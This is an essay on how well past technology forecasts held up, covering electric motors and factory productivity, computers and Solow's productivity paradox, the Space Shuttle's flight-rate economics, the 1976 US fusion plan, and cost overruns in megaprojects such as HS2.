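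*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that manufacturing productivity grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, after growing by less than 1% a year for about three decades. This is total factor productivity, or output relative to the combined input of labor and capital. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than a few separate inventions. David found that the spread of motors could statistically account for about half of the acceleration.

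That is a correlation across industries, and other things changed at the same time. The war and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade before, so employers had a strong new reason to save labor and keep experienced workers. Henry Ford's assembly methods were also spreading. David and Wright attribute the surge to electrification and the labor market together.

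### Cheap power or old factories?

The main rival explanation is that most factories couldn't buy cheap electricity until the utilities grew. In 1909 manufacturers generated their own electricity for 64% of their motor capacity. By 1919 utilities supplied 57%, thanks to steam turbines, which became cheaper with size, and alternating current, which could be transmitted over long distances. David and Wright accept part of this argument. They write that electrification gained real momentum from 1914–17, when utility rates fell substantially after adjusting for inflation.

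Fiszbein and colleagues compared industries that used a lot of power with those that used little, in large urban counties within 70 km of a hydroelectric plant and in counties farther away. The power-intensive industries gained most in the counties near the plants, as expected if cheap electricity raised productivity quickly. An industry in the top quarter for power use gained about 4% in labor productivity by 1900, relative to one in the bottom quarter, and about 11% by 1920. When the economists compared industries without regard to location, no gain appeared until 1930, which looks like David's long delay.

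They conclude that the main barrier was the price or absence of electricity, not the difficulty of reorganizing factories. Within about ten years, power-intensive industries near hydropower also had more capital per worker and a wider range of occupations.

The evidence for 1920 is stronger than the evidence for 1900. Fiszbein and colleagues had local figures on electricity use only for 1920, so they inferred the earlier effect from how close counties were to hydroelectric plants. Their main map of these plants dates from 1912, and some counties they counted as close to a plant may not have had one nearby in 1900. When they used a list of plants from 1900 instead, the results were much noisier but still showed gains by 1920.

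Records from individual factories suggest that existing plant also affected whether they electrified. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, followed 714 cotton mills in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, when the share using electricity rose from 5% to 83%. New mills adopted it first, and after 1915 they overwhelmingly opened with electric power. Of the 136 mills that entered the industry after 1919, only 19 lacked it. Three of those 19 had bought an existing factory, and five were in towns with no other electrified mill. Among older mills, those with steam engines were more likely to convert than those with water wheels, which were very cheap to run.

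Damron also found that access to power limited adoption. In other industries, factories within 30 km of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to use electricity than those more than 70 km away, but factories between 30 and 70 km away were not. Larger mills and better-capitalized firms were also more likely to electrify. The two explanations are compatible, because a factory without a nearby supply could not easily electrify, and one with a supply might still wait until its old equipment wore out. The remaining disagreement is about how long reorganization took once power was cheap and the owner was ready to build, and Fiszbein and colleagues have more direct evidence on this.

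Damron estimates a smaller gain than David's figures might suggest. Cotton mills that electrified raised their total factor productivity by about 9% relative to those that did not, whereas half of a five-point acceleration in annual growth, sustained for ten years, would compound to about 28%. Cotton may have gained less than other industries. Among 1,140 factories in other industries that Damron could trace from 1915 to 1920, electrification was associated with a rise of about 25% in output per worker. The records also do not show whether mills used group drive or unit drive, so the 9% may understate the benefit of a full redesign. In a simpler comparison, mills that ran only on electricity produced about 11% more per worker than mills without it, while those that combined it with steam or water had no clear advantage. But better-run mills may have been more likely to convert fully.

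### Forecasting output from motor efficiency

Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel for power made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of production. An engineer in 1895 who forecast the effect of motors on factory output from their efficiency alone would therefore have found a saving of 0.1 to 0.75% of total cost. Even if motors had eliminated the entire cost of driving machinery, including equipment and upkeep, Devine's figures imply that total cost would have fallen by about 5%, and certainly by less than 10%.

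The actual gains were much larger. Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported in 1901 that factories often produced 20 or 30% more after switching to electric drive, with the same space, machinery and workers. His examples came from enthusiasts, so Damron's 9% is a safer figure for comparison. Compared with 9%, a forecast of 0.75% has a level ratio of about 0.08, which is a very large slow error. The calculation included the energy that motors saved but left out what people could do with a factory that no longer needed shafts. It was therefore not an upper bound, even though it also left out every source of delay.

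An engineer who foresaw the redesigned factory but assumed that owners would build it immediately would have predicted the change too soon. For about 20 years, the forecast based on efficiency would have looked more accurate. Output per hour rose by only 28% between 1899 and 1919, and output per unit of capital fell. Over the next ten years, output per hour rose by 72%.

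## Computers and productivity

David set out to explain why computers were slow to pay off, but the hardware itself had met expectations. In 1965 Gordon Moore, an engineer who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for ten years, to about 65,000. The most complex chips of 1975 came within roughly a factor of two of that. He then lowered the rate to a doubling every two years, and the industry roughly kept to that pace for decades. The price of the computers that businesses bought fell by more than 17% a year between 1975 and 1996, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology. That compounds to a fall of about 98%.

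Forecasters did less well on what people would do with this power, even leaving aside the economist Herbert Simon's predictions of machine intelligence.

### Automation and jobs

In 1952 the management consultant John Diebold popularized the word "automation" in a book about factories run by self-correcting machines. By the early 1960s many people feared that such machines would put most workers out of a job. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of writers, academics and activists that included the chemist Linus Pauling, warned President Lyndon Johnson of this in a memorandum. It argued that computers and automatic machinery together had "almost unlimited productive capacity" and needed less and less human labor. Productivity had grown by more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963, and the committee expected it to grow faster from then on. It called for a guaranteed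 income because it believed people could no longer rely on jobs for a share of what the machines produced.

That August, Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress to study the same subject. In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the commission reached a different conclusion and rejected the idea that the country was about to have more productivity than its institutions could handle. It found that output per hour in the private economy had grown by 3.2% a year since 1947, compared with 2% over the previous 35 years. It thought the pace might increase, but it expected no sharp break in the next decade.

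The committee blamed machines for unemployment, which had stayed at or above 5.5% in the early 1960s, while the commission blamed weak demand for goods and services. A tax cut in 1964 was a rough test of the two explanations. Unemployment fell to about 5.0% by August 1964 and 3.8% by February 1966, according to the blog Conversable Economist (2014). Spending on the Vietnam War also helped, which supports the commission's explanation too, since that spending raised demand while firms kept buying computers.

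The committee expected no significant growth in private jobs in the coming years if computers spread through service industries, as many experts anticipated. The commission published Bureau of Labor Statistics projections that private jobs outside farming would rise from 48.6 million in 1964 to 61.1 million in 1975. The actual number was about 62 million. The commission was a little lucky, because its projection assumed 3% unemployment and the rate in 1975 was 8.5%. The labor force grew more than projected, which made up the difference.

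The committee expected change to come faster than it did, but its forecast has no timing ratio because the memorandum gave no dates. Productivity growth did not speed up, and neither group foresaw its sharp fall after 1973.

The commission was also too optimistic about how soon new technology affects the economy, at least for computers. It estimated from case studies of earlier inventions that a major discovery might take 14 years to reach commercial use and perhaps another 5 to have a large economic impact. Businesses began buying computers in the early 1950s, but computers made a large contribution to growth only in the late 1990s, more than 40 years later, according to the estimates described below. The comparison is somewhat harsh, since computers in the 1990s were very different from those in the 1950s.

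### The office of the future

The forecasts in BusinessWeek's *The Office of the Future* (1975) are easier to score because several included dates. Vincent Giuliano of the consulting firm Arthur D. Little expected business use of paper for records and correspondence to be declining by 1980. US office paper use peaked in 2000 and then fell by 40%, according to Connect Savannah's *The paperless office*. Giuliano was right about the direction, but the decline took 25 years to begin instead of 5, a timing ratio of 5.

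The skeptics also had bad timing. Abigail Sellen and Richard Harper's *The Myth of the Paperless Office*, which argued that technologies meant to replace paper had increased its use, came out just after American paper consumption peaked. *The paperless office twenty years later* (Briscoe, 2022) found that world paper consumption had since leveled out and begun to decline in most regions.

George Pake, who headed Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, did much better. He said that by 1995 he would have a screen and keyboard on his desk and would use them to call up documents and get his mail. That describes an ordinary American office of the mid-1990s quite well, so his timing ratio was about 1. His researchers were already using machines of this kind in 1975, so he was allowing 20 years for a technology that mostly existed. Xerox tried to sell it sooner. In 1981 it launched an office computer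 called the Star at $16,595 per workstation, not including printers and servers, and few companies bought it.

Evelyn Berezin, whose company sold text-editing typewriters, told BusinessWeek that changing how people work "always takes longer than we expect". She recalled that the computer industry in the 1950s had expected the whole world to convert to computers by 1960. An IBM vice-president said, "People will adapt nicely to office systems—if their arms are broken."

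Even instant adoption would have saved less time than the sales pitch implied. Walter Kleinschrod, who edited a trade magazine for office managers, suggested in the early 1970s that a well-run typing center with the latest equipment might speed up the work by 500 to 1,000%. But he also quoted findings that a secretary might spend only 19% of her time typing and proofreading, so eliminating both tasks would have freed less than a fifth of her day.

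### Solow's paradox and growth accounting

"You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics," Robert Solow wrote in *We'd better watch out* (1987), a book review in The New York Times. Solow was a leading theorist of economic growth and had served on the 1966 commission. US output per hour had grown by 3.4% a year from 1948 to 1973, but Issues in Science and Technology puts growth from 1979 to 1997 at only 1.2% a year. The slowdown lengthened the time output per hour would take to double from about 21 years to 58.

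In *Computers and Output Growth Revisited* (1994), Federal Reserve Board economists Oliner and Sichel used growth accounting to argue that people had expected too much of computers. This method divides the growth of output among the inputs that produced it. An input's contribution is roughly its share of total income multiplied by its growth rate. If computers account for 1% of all income and the stock of computers grows by 30% in a year, they add about 0.3 percentage points to growth. Labor, which accounts for roughly 60% of income, adds the same amount by growing 0.5%.

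In *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, Oliner and Sichel (2000) updated the calculation for US business outside farming. The contributions below differ slightly from the share multiplied by the growth rate because Oliner and Sichel calculated them year by year.

| Period | Hardware's share of income | Growth of hardware stock, per year | Hardware's contribution to output growth, per year | Growth of output per hour, per year |
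|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–90 | 1.0% | 31.4% | 0.28 points | 1.43% |
| 1991–95 | 1.4% | 17.5% | 0.24 points | 1.61% |
| 1996–99 | 1.8% | 36.0% | 0.62 points | 2.66% |

Software and communications equipment brought the total contribution for 1974–90 to about half a percentage point a year. This helped, but it was much too small to offset a fall of about two points in productivity growth. Solow saw computers everywhere because they were new and conspicuous, but most of the country's capital was still in buildings, vehicles and other machinery.

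Much of the income from a computer also went toward replacing it. Oliner and Sichel estimated that a personal computer in 1997 had to bring in 68% of its value in a year to match the return on other investments. Only 4 percentage points of that were net return, and the other 64 covered wear, obsolescence and the falling price of computers.

An important weakness of the method is its assumption that firms invest sensibly, so that every kind of capital earns the same net return. It therefore shows what computers would have contributed if they were worth their price, and it cannot show whether companies wasted the money. It also attributes most of the slowdown after 1973 to weaker growth in multifactor productivity, another name for total factor productivity, which Oliner and Sichel did not try to explain.

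Estimates of how much computers contribute to growth can vary widely with the assumptions behind them. The economist Michael Kiley assumed that installing new computers disrupts a firm's other work and estimated that hardware had reduced growth by 0.27 percentage points a year from 1985 to 1998. He expected the contribution to become positive once the investment boom ended. Karl Whelan assumed that computers stay fully productive until firms scrap them and estimated the contribution at 0.82 percentage points for 1996–98. Oliner and Sichel objected that Kiley's model implies a large drop in the cost of training and support when the boom ends, although even old computer systems need constant attention.

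### Other explanations of the paradox

*The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999) reviews competing explanations for why computers had not visibly raised productivity. The first is that computers made up only a small share of the economy. Another is that the benefits were real but the statistics did not capture them. Statisticians can count tons of steel, but they struggle to measure the output of banks and insurers, which were among the biggest buyers of computers. A cash machine that lets customers withdraw money at midnight may add nothing to a bank's measured output.

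Mismeasurement probably hid some of the gains, but it can explain the slowdown only if the error grew after 1973. A constant error would have lowered measured growth equally before and after. The revival of the late 1990s also counts against this explanation, because it appeared in much the same statistics.

Others blamed the software. Some large projects failed, and office workers spent hours learning programs that crashed and were soon replaced by new versions. A chip ten times as fast did not let anyone write letters ten times as fast. These problems surely reduced the return on computers, but programs were still crashing in the late 1990s, when productivity growth picked up.

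The remaining explanation, David's, is that firms had to reorganize before computers made them more productive, as factories had to with electric motors. *Estimating the Contribution of Computers to Productivity Growth* provides some direct evidence from 600 large US firms between 1987 and 1994. The estimated returns to computers were two to five times as high over seven years as over one year, as one would expect if firms took years to adapt. Part of the gap may be statistical, because errors in the data distort one-year changes more than seven-year changes. Firms also invested in training, new procedures and custom software. Official statistics mostly treated this spending as running costs, so measured productivity could be lower until the benefits arrived.

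Computers' small share and the slow pace of reorganization are compatible explanations, but the small share explains more of the period Solow was writing about. If computers had been producing large extra gains through reorganization, those gains should have appeared in multifactor productivity. Outside the computer and chip industries, multifactor productivity added only about 0.2 points a year to growth between 1974 and 1990. Reorganization could have had benefits that its costs offset at the time, but the net gain would still have been small.

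### The boom and its extrapolation

Productivity growth rose to 2.66% a year in 1996–99, so the people who had expected computers to raise it were right, though it happened later than they expected. Oliner and Sichel attributed about two thirds of the increase from the first half of the decade to information technology. Greater use of it accounted for 0.46 percentage points, and more efficient production of computers and their chips for 0.26. Their estimate is more credible because they used a method that had earlier shown a small effect, and they did not change its basic assumptions.

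Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, was more cautious and attributed much of the acceleration to the business cycle, since productivity often rises quickly when the economy is strong. Using revised data, he estimated that the underlying trend had risen by only about 0.5 percentage points, 0.3 of which came from computer manufacturing.

The internet had contributed very little to productivity growth by 1999, despite investors' excitement. Oliner and Sichel took a generous estimate of that year's online sales, $135 billion, and assumed that selling online saved 10% of the cost. That implied a saving of $15 billion, or about 0.2% of business output. Spread over four years, it added well under 0.1 percentage points a year to growth.

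In February 2000 they wrote that they suspected "a sizable portion" of the boost would last for the next several years. It did, and productivity growth stayed close to 3% a year through 2004, despite the stock market crash and the 2001 recession. The Congressional Budget Office, whose economic projections Congress uses for the federal budget, also raised its estimate of long-run productivity growth during the boom.

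Forecasters mistakenly treated the boom as permanent. By the formula above, hardware could go on adding 0.62 percentage points a year only if its share of income kept rising or firms kept enlarging their stock of computers by about 36% a year, or more than twentyfold in a decade. Productivity growth averaged about 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004 and about 1.3% from 2005 to 2016. A forecaster who extended the first rate for 12 years from 2004 would have expected output per hour to rise by 39%. It rose by about 17%, so the forecast gain would have been 2.3 times the actual gain. Ten-year projections made in 2000 missed by less because they included several years of fast growth.

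Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson describe the later slowdown as a return of Solow's paradox. They argue that weak statistics are compatible with optimism about new technology because the statistics describe the past and the optimism is about the future, and the two should differ most when an economy is reorganizing. The late 1990s give this argument some support. But a forecaster who relies on it needs to say how long the delay will last, because otherwise no number of disappointing years could count against the forecast.

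## The Space Shuttle and the 1976 fusion plan

Some forecasters state the conditions their forecasts depend on. In 1972, economists working for NASA calculated that a reusable Space Shuttle would pay for itself if it flew at least 25 to 30 times a year. In 1976, US government planners calculated that a demonstration fusion reactor could be running by 1998 if the program received about $15.5 billion. The Shuttle flew four or five times a year, and fusion got less than a third of the money. Although neither condition was met, parts of both forecasts can still be scored.

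### The economics of the Shuttle

NASA commissioned its analysis from Mathematica, a consulting firm chaired by Oskar Morgenstern, one of the founders of game theory. The firm's first report, in May 1971, dealt with a Shuttle whose two stages would both fly back for reuse. That design would have cost $12.8 billion to develop and equip, but only $4.6 million per flight. By January 1972, when Heiss and Morgenstern (1972), in *Economic Analysis of the Space Shuttle System*, reported on the alternatives, NASA wanted something cheaper to build. They favored a reusable orbiter with an external fuel tank and rocket boosters, which is roughly what NASA built. Their main assumptions, in 1970 dollars, were:

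- Flights: 624 between 1979 and 1990, or 514 without some of the military missions. That is 52 or 43 a year.
- Up-front cost: $7.5 billion, including five orbiters, a second launch site and a "Space Tug" for moving satellites to higher orbits, which NASA never built.
- Launch cost: $4.8 billion for 514 flights, or about $9.3 million each.
- Discount rate: 10% a year after inflation, so a dollar saved a year later counted as about 91 cents.

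With 514 flights, they estimated, the savings would justify up to $10.2 billion in up-front spending, comfortably more than the $7.5 billion needed.

Most of the Shuttle's projected savings were to come from satellites, which it would bring back to Earth for technicians to refurbish at about 39% of the price of new ones. Compared with a new family of expendable rockets, the Shuttle was expected to cost $5.5 billion more up front but save $4.0 billion on launches and $6.5 billion on satellites, before discounting. Without the satellite savings, it would have lost money even at 514 flights. In practice, Shuttle crews retrieved or repaired only a few satellites.

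The number of flights mattered so much because the up-front cost was fixed. If NASA had borrowed the $7.5 billion in 1979 and repaid it over 12 years at 10% interest, it would have owed about $1.1 billion a year no matter how often the Shuttle flew.

| Flights a year | Repayment per flight ($ million) | Total with launch cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | 21.2 | 30.5 |
| 43 | 25.6 | 34.9 |
| 30 | 36.7 | 46.0 |
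| 5 | 220.1 | 229.4 |

Going from 43 flights a year to 5 multiplies the cost of each flight by more than six, even if nothing goes over budget.

### What the Shuttle cost

NASA's 1972 program description, *Space Shuttle*, scheduled the first crewed orbital tests for 1978. The first took place in April 1981, which gives a timing ratio of about 1.5. NASA had flown fewer than 40 missions by the end of 1990, so the forecast of 514 by then has a level ratio of about 14. The Shuttle flew 135 missions in 30 years.

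The policy researchers Roger Pielke and Radford Byerly put the Shuttle program's cost from 1971 to 2010 at $192 billion in 2010 dollars, or about $1.5 billion per flight (Pielke 2011, *Space Shuttle Costs*). Heiss and Morgenstern's figures for development and launches come to about $24 million per flight without interest, or roughly $110 million in 2010 dollars. The program's cost per flight was therefore about 13 times what their figures imply.

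Most of that ratio comes from NASA flying fewer missions than forecast. By Pielke's figures, NASA had spent about $98 billion by 1990, in 2010 dollars. The 1972 forecast for the same period comes to about $57 billion. The two totals don't cover exactly the same items, but NASA seems to have spent less than twice the forecast amount and flown about a fourteenth of the forecast missions.

### Why the Shuttle flew so seldom

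The forecast assumed that NASA and the military would have enough satellites to launch. Heiss and Morgenstern pointed out that the United States had averaged the equivalent of 61 Shuttle flights a year between 1964 and 1969. But US launches had already fallen to about 30 a year by 1970, and satellites were lasting longer, so fewer needed replacing. NASA's list of missions was shrinking too. In May 1971, Mathematica's main case had 736 flights. Eight months later, Mathematica used 624 and 514.

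Preparing the shuttle between flights also took too long to meet the forecasts. With five orbiters, 43 to 52 flights a year would have required launching each one every five or six weeks. In 1985, the shuttle's busiest year, NASA managed nine flights, about a fifth of the lower forecast. Technicians had to inspect thousands of heat-resistant tiles and service the engines after each flight, and the program needed 35,000 people to maintain the vehicles, according to Physics Today's *Cheap access to space still a distant dream* (2011).

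NASA lost the orbiter Challenger and its crew in January 1986 and grounded the fleet for more than two and a half years. The government then moved most commercial and military satellites back to expendable rockets, which further reduced demand for the shuttle. NASA lost a second orbiter, Columbia, in 2003. At a rate of two losses in 135 flights, a program of 514 flights would have lost seven or eight orbiters, more than the whole planned fleet. The accidents can't explain the initial shortfall in flights, because the flight rate was already far below the forecast in 1985.

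NASA's figures for 1993 also make it possible to estimate what launches would have cost at the planned rate of 43 a year. NASA estimated that canceling one flight that year would save $44.4 million, according to GAO's *Space Transportation*, a report by congressional auditors. That is about 1.4 times Heiss and Morgenstern's launch cost, which comes to about $31 million in 1993 prices. But the saving was only about a tenth of what it cost to operate a flight. The rest, about $400 million, paid for staff and facilities that NASA needed to fly even eight or nine times a year. That comes to $3.2 billion a year for eight flights, or about $75 million each if spread over 43, which would have brought the total to nearly $120 million per launch. So even if NASA had flown 43 times a year without hiring anyone else, each launch would have cost almost four times Heiss and Morgenstern's estimate.

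Forecasters did much better once they had a record to work from. In 1992 Pielke and Byerly used eight years of Shuttle experience to project the next 20 years. They expected 8 flights a year at about $800 million each, in 2010 dollars. NASA flew 4.7 a year at about $1 billion each, so the actual cost per flight was about 1.25 times their projection. Like earlier forecasters, they expected too many flights.

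### The 1976 fusion plan

*Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) made its forecast conditional on funding. It came from the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which had taken over research from the Atomic Energy Commission. ERDA's planners noted that others would decide the funding, so they described five paths. Most led through a series of larger test machines to a demonstration reactor, probably a tokamak, which holds extremely hot gas in a doughnut-shaped magnetic field.

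| Path | Demonstration reactor | Total cost from 1978 (billions of 1978 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| I. Steady research | Perhaps never | – |
| II. Moderate expansion | 2005 | 16.2 |
| III. Aggressive | 1998 | 15.5 |
| IV. Accelerated | 1993 | 14.8 |
| V. Maximum effort | About 1990 | 20.1 |

Path II cost more than Path III because it was slower and had to pay for staff and laboratories for more years. According to *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000), ERDA treated Path III as its reference case, but the administration chose a slower pace with smaller budgets. In 1980 Congress passed a law that set the year 2000 as the target for a demonstration reactor, but it did not appropriate the money to meet that target.

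The actual budgets are in *OFES and DP Budgets for Fusion, 1953-2002*, a table from the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. This comparison is in millions of 1978 dollars.

| Fiscal year | Path II | Path III | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 303 | 410 | 332 |
| 1982 | 403 | 755 | 328 |
| 1988 | 572 | 879 | 196 |
| 1995 | 600 | 1,041 | 166 |

From 1978 to 1998 the government spent about $4.6 billion, 30% of the cost of Path III. Spending fell below even Path II in 1980 and stayed below it.

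### Was the fusion plan ever tested?

Stephen Dean, who led the planning, argues that the country never tried the 1976 fusion plan. Dean (2004), in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*, points out that the government built none of the major machines that were supposed to follow the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton. His argument is strong because nobody can build a demonstration reactor without the test machines that come before it, and the shortfall was far too large for better management to make up.

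But there are good reasons to doubt that full funding would have produced a reactor by 1998, because the date also depended on fairly good experimental results. With the same Path III funding, ERDA's dates for a tokamak ranged from 1995 if the results were good to 2005 if they were disappointing. If the results were poor, the planners would have had to reassess the whole approach.

Researchers were also a long way from a working reactor in 1976. The hot gas in their experiments typically reached a tenth to a fifth of the temperature a reactor would need. They heated it with beams of about 0.3 megawatts, while a reactor might need 100 megawatts. The planners listed 21 areas of physics and engineering that needed progress, from radiation damage to plant maintenance. In the early 1980s, experimenters found that tokamaks held heat less well as heating power increased, a problem that more money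 could have helped them study but not prevent.

TFTR, the machine that Congress did fund, was expected by ERDA to start in mid-1981 and first ran in December 1982, for a timing ratio of about 1.3. It did not use the intended reactor fuel, a mixture of two forms of hydrogen, until 1993, and at its best it produced about a quarter as much fusion power as the heating power supplied. Budget cuts delayed some of that work, so technical problems don't fully explain the slow progress after 1982. But the dates had begun to slip even when budgets were rising quickly. In 1974, the AEC moved its estimate for a demonstration reactor from the mid-1990s to the late 1990s.

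Laser fusion offers a rough comparison because the US nuclear weapons program funded it much more reliably. Dean wrote in 2004 that the National Ignition Facility in California aimed to ignite a fuel pellet around 2010. It succeeded in December 2022, for a timing ratio of about 3. Laser fusion involves different physics, so this delay is weak evidence about tokamaks, but it shows that a fusion date can slip badly even with reliable funding.

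With full funding, a demonstration reactor would probably have come well after 1998, though much sooner than it will now. As of 2026, no fusion plant supplies electricity to a grid. ITER, an international tokamak under construction in France, is meant to produce more fusion power than the heating power it receives, but in 2024 its managers postponed operation with reactor fuel to 2039. Private companies aim for earlier dates. If ERDA had predicted 1998 unconditionally, its timing ratio would be at least 2.3.

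### What a stated condition excuses

The lack of money largely excuses ERDA's planners for missing the 1998 date, because they had made separate forecasts for different levels of funding. At the lowest level, they wrote, a practical system "might never be built". Actual funding was closest to that level, and no practical system has been built so far. This is consistent with the forecast, but almost any outcome would be, because the planners wrote only that a system "might" never be built.

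Heiss and Morgenstern deserve less credit. They published a break-even point, so any reader could see that five flights a year would lose money. But they concentrated on programs of 400 to 650 flights, and the actual number was less than a tenth of 400. They also concluded that development was "economically justified", which would be true only if that many flights were likely.

Their own numbers suggest how likely the flights had to be. At 514 flights, the Shuttle would come out ahead by $2.7 billion, the difference between $10.2 billion in benefits and $7.5 billion in costs. Extending their estimates down to five flights a year gives benefits of about $2.2 billion, for a loss of $5.3 billion. If those were the only two possibilities, the expected gain would be positive only if the probability of the busy program, *p*, satisfied

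2.7*p* > 5.3(1 − *p*),

which means that *p* had to be greater than about two thirds. With US launches already down by half and the list of missions shrinking, that was a lot of confidence to ask for. Michael Griffin, who ran NASA in 2007, said that year that the weekly flight rate was "never credible" (quoted in *Criticism of the Space Shuttle program*), although by then he had the benefit of hindsight.

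ERDA's condition was more plausible when its planners stated it. The fusion budget had risen from $57 million in 1974 to $166 million in 1976, and Congress was pressing for faster progress. But Path III required Congress to keep voting for large budgets for two decades, including after energy prices fell. The planners gave no probability for this. Suppose they had put the chance of full funding at one in four, and the chance of a reactor by 1998 with that funding at one in two. If a reactor was very unlikely without the money, the overall chance of one by 1998 would have been about one in eight. Because the full funding never came, the one-in-two estimate was not tested. The lack of funding is evidence about the one-in-four estimate, but a single case can't show that it was wrong. If a forecaster's conditions keep failing more often than the stated probabilities imply, the forecaster is too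 optimistic about the conditions, even if the technical estimates are good.

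## Megaproject costs and schedules

The Shuttle and the fusion plan are too few cases to show whether forecasts tend to err in one direction. Construction budgets are better evidence, because governments and companies have approved thousands of them and recorded what they eventually paid. Planners normally add a reserve for problems, so a budget is not a purely idealized forecast. If budgets still prove too low, planners underestimate problems even when they try to allow for them.

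Researchers usually call a project a megaproject if it costs more than $1 billion. The size of its overrun depends on which estimate they compare with the final cost. Suppose engineers price a bridge at $100 million in an early study, and the government approves it at $130 million, signs contracts for $150 million and finally pays $160 million. The overrun is 60% against the early study, 23% against the approved budget and 7% against the contracts. Not adjusting for inflation would increase any of these figures.

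Bent Flyvbjerg, a planning researcher at Oxford and the IT University of Copenhagen, has built the largest collection of such records. His cost ratio divides a project's actual cost by the estimate at the final decision to build, both adjusted for inflation, so a 50% overrun is a ratio of 1.5. He uses that estimate because he wants to know how well informed the decision makers were.

### Overruns by type of project

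*Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) uses a database of more than 16,000 projects, 11,011 of which have comparable cost figures. Many of the projects are much smaller than megaprojects. They are grouped into 23 types, twelve of which are shown here, and the average project size for each type ranges from $35 million to $19.5 billion.

| Project type | Projects | Mean overrun | Share overrunning by more than 50% |
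|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Electricity transmission | 50 | 8% | 4% |
| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7% |
| Pipelines | 437 | 14% | 10% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Bridges | 61 | 26% | 21% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| Information technology (IT) | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 75% | 37% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 157% | 76% |
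| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 233% | 52% |

Dan Gardner, who wrote a book with Flyvbjerg about the database, gives the combined record in Mind Tools' *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023). Just under half of projects met their budget, about 8.5% met both budget and schedule, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. The test is strict because a project fails whether it finishes a week late or takes twice as long as planned.

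### Why the mean misleads

Of the 11,011 projects, 5,596 (51%) went over budget. The median project therefore finished very close to its budget, but the mean overrun was about 52%, because a fairly small number of projects had very large overruns. strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* reports that the 18% of IT projects that overran by more than half had a mean overrun of 447%. If that figure and the 73% mean in the table describe roughly the same projects, the other 82% came in about 10% under budget on average.

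A single extreme case can move the mean of a small group. *Do Projects Learn Across Space and Time?* (2026) lists cost overruns for 23 Olympic Games, including an estimate for Paris 2024, with a mean of 159% and a median of 118%. Without Montreal 1976, which overran by 720%, the mean falls to 134% and the median hardly changes.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe the extreme cases with a Pareto distribution, in which doubling the cost ratio divides the share of projects that exceed it by 2^α. They estimate that α is 2.63 for the first four types in the table, so each doubling leaves about a sixth as many projects. For all other types together, α is 0.97, so each doubling leaves about half. When α is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite mean, because extreme cases become rarer too slowly to offset their size. Actual project costs are finite, and 0.97 is so close to 1 that being just below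 rather than just above 1 should make little difference. In practice, an average of past overruns can be far too low for the next group of projects, which may include a larger overrun than any so far.

### One railway, several overruns

High Speed Two (HS2) is a railway under construction between London and Birmingham. The British government first expected it to cost £32.7 billion in 2011 prices and to open in 2026, according to Hello Rayo's *HS2 could cost more than £100 billion*. That estimate also covered lines to Manchester and Leeds, which the government later canceled.

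When construction began in 2020, the estimate for the Birmingham line alone was £35–45 billion in 2019 prices. The Transport Secretary's *HS2 6-monthly report to Parliament* (Alexander, 2026) gave a new range of £87.7–102.7 billion, which combines past spending in the prices of each year with future work in 2025 prices. In 2019 prices, the new range is £70.9–82.2 billion, or 1.8 to 2.0 times the 2020 estimate. Without the price adjustment, the ratio would be 2.3 to 2.5.

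HS2 Ltd, the state company building the line, is aiming for £93.2 billion, which is £48.6 billion more than the funding approved in 2020. The National Audit Office's *High Speed Two reset* (2026) reproduces the company's explanation of the increase, which the auditors did not check:

- Inflation: 34%, or about £16.5 billion.
- Underestimated cost and time: 32%, or about £15.6 billion.
- Inefficient work: 23%, or about £11.2 billion.
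- Changes of scope: 11%, or about £5.3 billion.

The company uses "changes of scope" to mean necessary work that the original plan missed, which is closer to underestimation than to a client asking for a bigger railway. The government's changes mostly made the project smaller. In 2026, for example, it cut the top speed from 360 to 320 km/h, which HS2 Ltd expects to save £1–2.5 billion.

The company does not list delay separately, although longer work adds to wages and site expenses. In 2020 the government expected the full line to open between 2031 and 2036. It now expects an opening between May 2040 and December 2043, a timing ratio of roughly 1.5 to 1.9. Alexander reported that civil engineering was at least four years behind schedule and that planners had allowed three years too little for testing. In a 2025 review, the company's new chief executive concluded that construction had started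 too soon.

Vickers (2026) reports in *Inside The Government's Plan To Restore HS2's Birmingham-Manchester Link* that Andy Burnham's government intends to bring back the canceled route to Manchester. If it does, analysts could calculate very different overruns for HS2, depending on which version of the railway they compare with which estimate.

### Honest optimism and deliberate understatement

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called a common form of optimism bias the "planning fallacy". People predict how long a job will take by imagining the steps in their own plan, and they neglect how long similar jobs took. Kahneman experienced this in the 1970s while helping to write a school curriculum. His team expected to finish in about two years, and nobody in the group had an obvious reason to lie about the date. A colleague who knew of similar teams recalled that about 40% had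 never finished and the others had taken at least seven years. The team kept to its plan and needed another eight years.

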